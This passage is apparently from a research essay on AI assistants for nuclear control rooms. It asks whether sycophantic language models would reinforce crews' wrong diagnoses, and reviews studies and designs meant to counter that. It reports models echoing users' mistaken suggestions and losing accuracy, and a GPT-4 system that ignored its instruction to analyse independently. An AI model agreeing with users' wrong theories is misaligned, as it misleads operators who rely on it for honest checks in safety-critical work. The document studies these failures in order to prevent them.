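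Expertise can help protect crews from fixation. The crews who noticed that the containment building was too dry could do so only because they knew how wet it should have been. But expertise can also help crews explain away a leak, because it takes training to know that cooling the plant lowers the pressurizer level. In one crew, the shift supervisor told the operator, "It's shrinking you down", when the relief valve was also leaking. They realized their mistake a few minutes later, when the drain tank's high-level alarm sounded. The pathologists described earlier were experts too, and a model that shared their mistake still seemed to sway them.

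Colleagues who can object are probably a stronger protection, and one run in the study accidentally tested what happens without them. Everyone except the supervising operator already knew the fault. They accurately reported the facts, including that level was rising while pressure fell, but did not connect them. When the run ended, the supervising operator had not found the leak or noticed that the condition for injection was met. This was only one person, but the result suggests that live plant data won't protect someone who has nobody to think with. But another crew, in which everyone took part, also saw all the main signs of the leak and couldn't put them together.

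Crews also have a hierarchy. In the version with a recovered water supply, seven crews debated injection after noticing low pressure or level. For three of them, the recorded reasons for holding off included the shift supervisor's opinion. Two of those supervisors were right and one was wrong. If an assistant had agreed with the one who was wrong, a junior operator who disagreed would have had to argue against both the supervisor and the assistant.

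Roth and colleagues also rated the crews' teamwork on scales from 1 to 7. The four weakest performances scored lower on communication (3.5 against 4.9), coordination and adaptability. The difference in openness, the rating closest to willingness to challenge one another, was not statistically significant. One researcher transcribed the tapes and then did all the ratings, and so knew how each crew had done.

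Time pressure makes careful checking harder. Crews had to hunt for the hidden leak while also cooling the plant. Those that split into two groups reached the cooldown procedure in 33 minutes on average, while those that alternated between the two jobs took 52. Crews under that pressure would welcome a quick answer from an assistant, but someone would still have to find time to check it.

The crews probably also did better in the simulator than they would on a real shift. They knew that the researchers were studying how people diagnose challenging emergencies, so they had reason to expect a hidden fault, whereas most faults an operator sees on a real shift turn out to be what they look like.

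I expect trained crews to be harder to mislead than the students who debugged programs with a sycophantic chatbot, especially in an emergency that the procedures cover well. This is a judgment, since none of these crews had an assistant. Training and procedures seem to offer the least protection to an operator who is alone with a familiar fault and asks the assistant before asking a colleague.

### What the prototypes have been tested on

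Researchers have begun to build assistants for control rooms. Two prototypes handle the operator's hypothesis very differently, but the reported results for both lack a test with an operator whose hypothesis is wrong.

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that mostly keeps the operator out of the diagnosis. A program reads 33 measurements from a simulated gas-cooled reactor and classifies the fault. Other components then match the fault to a procedure, estimate how likely the operator is to make a mistake, and require human approval if the risk is too high. The classifier could be wrong, but an operator's wrong diagnosis would not be the cause. The results the paper summarizes concern overload caused by the interface, limits on unsafe recommendations, and help finding the right screen.

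*An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* describes an assistant that takes typed questions. Its software adds the latest sensor readings to each question and sends both to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model therefore receives the readings even if the operator leaves them out, but it also receives the operator's wording. In the search tests, the wording of questions swayed some models even when they had the right evidence.

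Two prototypes are too few to show that nobody has tried this. The second would suit the comparison of neutral and leading questions described earlier.

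## What would make an assistant break a fixation instead?

Crews stuck on a wrong diagnosis usually need someone with a fresh point of view, who can be hard to find at a plant at four in the morning. An assistant could offer that view if it isn't told the crew's theory, because it then can't echo it. At Three Mile Island, George Kunder reached the control room about 45 minutes into the accident, and Leland Rogers asked about the block valve about two hours in. An assistant connected to the instruments could have assessed the same readings after five minutes and again every few minutes, each time in a new conversation that didn't mention what the crew believed. It would still have needed accurate manuals, and the manufacturer's were wrong about the pressurizer.

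Language models may also be good enough at diagnosis for this role. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases each. Doctors using ordinary reference works averaged 75%, while GPT-4 alone averaged 87%. Written cases suit a language model, because somebody has already gathered the findings and put them into words, but GPT-4 is several generations old.

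In the earlier arithmetic, a wrong diagnosis went uncorrected with probability 0.002 when the crew had no assistant, and 0.00275 when they had a sycophantic one whose agreement made them neglect other checks. Suppose the assistant instead receives only the readings and misses one error in ten. Even if its accidental agreement makes the crew just as careless, the probability falls to 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005, a quarter of the risk without any assistant. This estimate assumes the one-in-ten miss rate and that the crew listens when the assistant disagrees.

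### Asking before telling

The wiki entry on *Sycophancy* proposes that operators consult the assistant before stating their own conclusion. It reports no trial of this rule, so the best evidence comes from medicine.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 wrote down their diagnoses first, then pasted them into the system along with the case. GPT-4 had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering anything the doctor had written, but it didn't reliably do so. Its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of 29 sampled cases where it had received them, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where it had not. The sample covered just two patients, and some of the copied diagnoses may have been right, but the result suggests that the software should keep the operator's theory out of the model's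 input instead of instructing the model to ignore it.

Letting the assistant go first creates the opposite risk, that the operator will adopt its mistakes. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they made their own assessment before seeing it. The earlier work it reviews found marginal gains from this order, or none. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85% and those who saw it second averaged 82%. That difference was not statistically significant, but the doctors who saw it first scored significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

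A control room could avoid both risks by having the operator and the model work separately. The operator would record a diagnosis where the model couldn't read it, the model would analyse the readings, and the software would then show both. The drawback is that the operator has to reopen a question that seemed settled, which *Who Goes First?* compares to recovering from an interruption.

Perhaps it would be enough for the operator to word the diagnosis as a question. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable matters, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each question into statements with the same content but different degrees of certainty, from a bare claim to "I am convinced". Three models answered, and two models graded the answers for sycophancy on a scale from 0 to 15. Answers to questions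 scored close to zero, while answers to statements scored 24 percentage points higher, and their scores rose as the user sounded more certain.

Dubois and colleagues then tried three countermeasures on the statements. They estimate that telling the model to answer "without being sycophantic" cut the odds of a higher sycophancy score by a factor of about 1.9. Having the model rewrite the statement as a question before answering cut the odds by a factor of 2.6. Having a separate model do the rewriting and pass on only the question worked best, cutting the odds by a factor of 5.4.

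None of this would help the operator at the pump, because the rewriting instruction leaves questions as they are, and "Why is the flow transmitter reading low again?" is already a question. Its presupposition would remain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, advises people to ask "Is X true?" instead of stating a belief. "Is the transmitter faulty?" can be answered no, but it still names only one possible cause. The experiment also used topics with no correct answer, so it can't show whether rewriting makes a diagnosis more accurate.

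Changing a single phrase is not a reliable fix either. Parikh's results varied so much between leading phrases that a plant testing its assistant with only one phrase could easily conclude that a problem is solved when it isn't.

The question's wording would have to change more thoroughly, for example to "The flow reading on the cooling pump has dropped by a third. What could explain this, and which readings would tell the explanations apart?" A separate model could rewrite questions this way, though Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting may subtly change the question's meaning.

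The larger difficulty is that operators usually turn to an assistant after they have formed a theory. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study, trainee doctors in Germany typically developed their own ideas about a case and then used a language model to verify or challenge them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." A rule that operators must ask the assistant before forming a theory works against this habit, and it applies when they may not feel they need help. Even operators who follow the rule can pass on a theory through the readings they choose to type.

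Software could avoid this by sending the model every relevant reading as soon as the first alarm sounds, before anyone types anything. Because the maintenance log could still mislead the model, the software could run the analysis once with the log and once without, and show the operator any differences between the results.

Withholding the operator's theory also discards useful information, because operators are often right. In the search tests by Xiao and Yu, correct suggestions from the user raised models' accuracy by 2 to 30.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna gained the full 30.5 points from a correct suggestion and lost 43.5 from a wrong one. It would therefore be more accurate on average with the suggestion if users were right more than 59% of the time (43.5 / 74).

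Average accuracy is a poor way to judge an assistant that is meant to check an operator's diagnosis. When the assistant is right only because the operator supplied the answer, the operator learns nothing new. All the accuracy the assistant loses is in cases where the operator needed correcting.

### Separating observations from guesses

In a real conversation, the operator's theory will sometimes reach the assistant anyway. In *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, Marozzo and Liò describe a system designed to treat the user's theory as a guess. Their example is an apartment's water pump that sometimes fails to start. If the user reports that the pump hums but doesn't start, the system records this as an observation. If the user blames the non-return valve, the system may add the valve to its list of possible causes, but it doesn't count the user's belief as evidence.

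The system has one language model play three roles. An interviewer questions the user and proposes a diagnosis. An investigator keeps a list of possible causes, each weighted by how plausible it seems. A critic looks for findings that would count against the leading explanation.

Suppose the interviewer blames the pressure switch, which turns the motor on, and the investigator blames the starting capacitor, which helps the motor begin to turn. The critic then asks whether the motor hums or is silent when it fails to start. A hum means the motor is getting power, which counts against the switch. The capacitor could still be fine, with something jamming the motor, so the critic may also ask about unusual noises. If the interviewer and the investigator agree, the system still looks for a rival cause it hasn't yet tested against their diagnosis.

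After each informative answer, the investigator updates the weights:

new weight of cause i = wᵢφᵢ / (w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …)

Here w is a cause's old weight and φ measures how well the answer fits that cause. Marozzo and Liò let any single answer favour one cause over another by a factor of two at most. If two causes start out level, one answer can move them only to 67% and 33%, and it takes four answers favouring the same cause to push it above 90%. This cap prevents a single misleading answer from dominating the weights, but it also weakens decisive evidence such as the motor current. The system keeps the interviewer's diagnosis unless it can cite an observation that favours the investigator's, so the weights alone don't determine the final diagnosis.

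Marozzo and Liò tested the system on 100 repair cases from online forums, each with a reported solution. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the investigation, played the user, and graded the diagnoses from 0 to 100. When playing the user, it had access only to what the forum thread had revealed before the solution. A diagnosis that named the right subsystem but the wrong part would get about 75, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

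The system averaged 79.2, compared with 72.8 for a simpler method in which the model reasoned about the problem and asked follow-up questions. Without the critic, the system scored 74.0 and lost most of its advantage. The confidence intervals for the two methods overlap, but the system had a similar lead when Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Terra ran the investigation.

Listing more causes did not by itself lead to better diagnoses. Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores many lines of reasoning, listed 21 possible causes per case but scored only 61.5. Marozzo and Liò's system listed nine, and would have scored 89.2 if it had always picked the best one. An assistant can therefore list the clogged strainer as a possible cause and still blame the transmitter.

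Marozzo and Liò also ran ten cases with and without a plausible wrong guess from the user. The guess lowered the average score from 80.0 to 76.0 and the number of exactly correct diagnoses from six to five. In two of the ten cases, the system chose the wrong cause the user had suggested. With so few cases, the true rate of this error could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

The test didn't compare the system with any other on those ten pairs. An ordinary chatbot might also have adopted the user's cause in two cases, or it might have done so in seven, so we can't conclude from the test that separating guesses from observations made the system harder to mislead. The users in the test also stated their guesses openly. The operator at the pump never writes "I think", so software that looks for openly stated guesses might record "the transmitter is reading low again" as an observation.

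### Instructions to look for contrary evidence

Adding a sentence or two to an assistant's instructions is much easier than building a new system around it. Jhaveri and colleagues tried this in their version of Wason's number game, using two methods that psychologists had developed for people. "Think in opposites" tells the model to pick one property of its last test and try numbers with the opposite property, so after rising numbers it might try falling ones. "Dual goal" tells the model to look for two rules at once, one for the numbers that fit and another for those that don't. A test that fails the first rule then counts as an example of the second.

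On average, these instructions raised the share of games in which models found the rule from 42% to 56%. The results for the six models that reasoned before answering match that average. The five that answered directly found the rule in about 19% of games without the instructions. The thinking-in-opposites instruction raised their average to 25%, but the dual-goal instruction lowered it to 13%. Since the guesses in this game were the models' own, the results don't show whether the instructions would help a model question an operator's theory.

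Some of the benefit remained without the instructions. Jhaveri and colleagues trained two models on their own answers from games in which they had been thinking in opposites. Both models then did better in a different game that involved working out which objects switched on a machine. The training also helped the smaller model correct itself in mathematics. When it was told that an answer was wrong and allowed up to five more attempts, it eventually solved 60% of the problems in a competition set, up from 33% before the training. The larger model's improvement in mathematics was not statistically significant.

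Xiao and Yu tested instructions on models that had received a wrong suggestion from the user. One instruction told the model to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering. Another told it to read at least one source supporting each candidate answer.

| Model | Accuracy lost to the wrong suggestion | Change when told to seek contrary evidence | Change when told to read both sides |
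|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 points | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 points | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 points | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 points | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 points | −10.5 | −12.5 |

An instruction to seek contrary evidence restored almost all the accuracy GPT-5.6 Sol had lost. MiniMax, given the same instruction, opened documents supporting the right answer more often but became less accurate. GLM-5 improved by 30 points although it opened those documents only slightly more often, so the instruction must have changed mainly how it used them. A plant would have to test an instruction on the model it meant to use, and again whenever the model changed.

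Xiao and Yu describe these trials as exploratory. They gave the instructions only to models that had received a wrong suggestion, so the results don't show how often the same instructions would make a model abandon a right answer.

A general instruction not to be sycophantic can backfire. In *SWAYed by False Premises*, such an instruction made a Llama model agree with users more, while Claude Haiku and Claude Opus overcorrected and became more likely to disagree with users than they were without it. Dubois and colleagues found that a similar instruction helped, but their scale started at zero sycophancy, so it could not measure excessive disagreement.

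### Critics that don't wait for a question

All of these measures depend on the operator consulting the assistant, and an operator who feels sure may never do so. Engineers were building programs that object without being asked long before language models existed. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, published an introduction to these "critiquing systems" in 2003. A critiquing system takes a description of the problem and the user's proposed solution, which may be incomplete, and returns a critique. It can work with limited knowledge, presumably because finding a flaw in a plan takes less knowledge than producing the plan. The introduction recommends these systems for situations where users want to keep the decision in their own hands.

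*Critiquing* (1996), a dissertation, describes TraumaTIQ, a system that evaluated emergency doctors' plans for treating injured patients. It was meant to intervene before a mistake did harm, even with incomplete information. Its evaluations significantly predicted expert judges' overall ratings of the cases. This suggests that its objections made medical sense, but it doesn't show that doctors changed their plans because of them.

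A control-room critic could often infer the crew's theory from their actions. If the operator flushed the sensing lines and the flow reading didn't change, the critic could point that out and add that the motor current was down. At Three Mile Island, a critic could have objected to the reduced injection once the coolant began to boil, five and a half minutes into the accident. The foldout page in modern emergency procedures serves much the same purpose, but only for conditions its writers foresaw.

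A critic must be given the operator's plan, which conflicts with the advice to withhold the operator's theory. This was not a problem for older critics, which ran on fixed rules and had no tendency to agree with anyone, but it might be for a language model. One way to resolve the conflict is to have the model commit to a list of causes based on the readings alone before anything compares that list with the crew's plan. An ordinary program could make the comparison. The system built by Everett and colleagues left this step to GPT-4, which was supposed to produce a table of its agreements and disagreements with the doctor but omitted it in 10% of the cases in which the doctor had answered first.

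The wiki entry on *Sycophancy* also suggests having a model play devil's advocate. This guarantees an objection, but an assistant that always objects gives the operator no more information than one that always agrees. The objection is useful only for the specific evidence or test it brings up.

### When the operator was right

Most diagnoses are correct, so even an accurate critic can be wrong most of the times it objects. Suppose that crews get one diagnosis in 100 wrong, and that the critic objects to 90% of wrong diagnoses and 5% of right ones. In 1,000 diagnoses, it will raise 9 justified objections and about 50 unjustified ones. Crews would soon start to ignore its objections, as they do other nuisance alarms.

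The critic would do better if it waited for a sign of trouble, such as a repair that had no effect. Perhaps 40% of the diagnoses that reach that stage are wrong. With the same error rates, the critic would then raise 36 justified objections and 3 unjustified ones for every 100 diagnoses. However, the strainer would go on clogging while the critic waited.

False challenges can do harm as well as annoy people. In the medical trial, doctors who consulted the AI after answering scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12. In the simulated emergencies described earlier, an assistant that always disputed the cooldown explanation would have been wrong in five of seven runs and might have led some crews to start an injection they didn't need.

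A plant might use a second model to settle disagreements. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) tested second opinions in three randomized experiments on people making decisions with an AI. When people always saw a second opinion, they relied less on the AI when it was wrong but also rejected more of its good advice. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from other people or another AI. Letting people request a second opinion reduced over-reliance in some cases without making them reject more good advice. Fixated crews most need a second opinion but are unlikely to request one, so they would gain least from this arrangement.

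Careful questioning also takes time. Marozzo and Liò's system asked an average of 5.2 questions per case, compared with 3.7 for the simpler interactive method. If each answer took half a minute, 5.2 questions would take more than two and a half minutes. The crew at Three Mile Island cut back injection after about four and a half minutes. An assistant with access to the instruments could look up many of the answers itself, but its own reasoning may also take longer. Thinking in opposites made one of Jhaveri and colleagues' models produce about 40% more text per turn.

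The effect on trust is harder to predict. Ten technically trained people tried Marozzo and Liò's system on problems of their own. They trusted its solutions more than those of a chatbot that answered immediately (4.5 against 2.9 out of 5), but rated it lower on time efficiency (3.0 against 4.8). Nobody checked whether the solutions were right, and none of these people had to answer questions during an emergency. Participants in the formaldehyde simulation, by contrast, tended to abandon an AI that seemed to contradict the procedures.

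A challenge would probably disrupt the operator least if the assistant asked for a reading instead of proposing a rival diagnosis. An operator can answer "Has the motor current changed since the flow dropped?" in a few seconds. If the transmitter has failed, the current will be steady and the operator can continue with the correct diagnosis. If the strainer is clogged, the operator will see the evidence on the panel and won't have to take the assistant's word for it. The assistant would have to know which reading to ask about, and nobody seems to have tested whether crews respond better to this kind of challenge.

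Rogers's question about the block valve was this kind of challenge. The first answer he got may well have been wrong, so the assistant should read the motor current itself and show the reading alongside the question.
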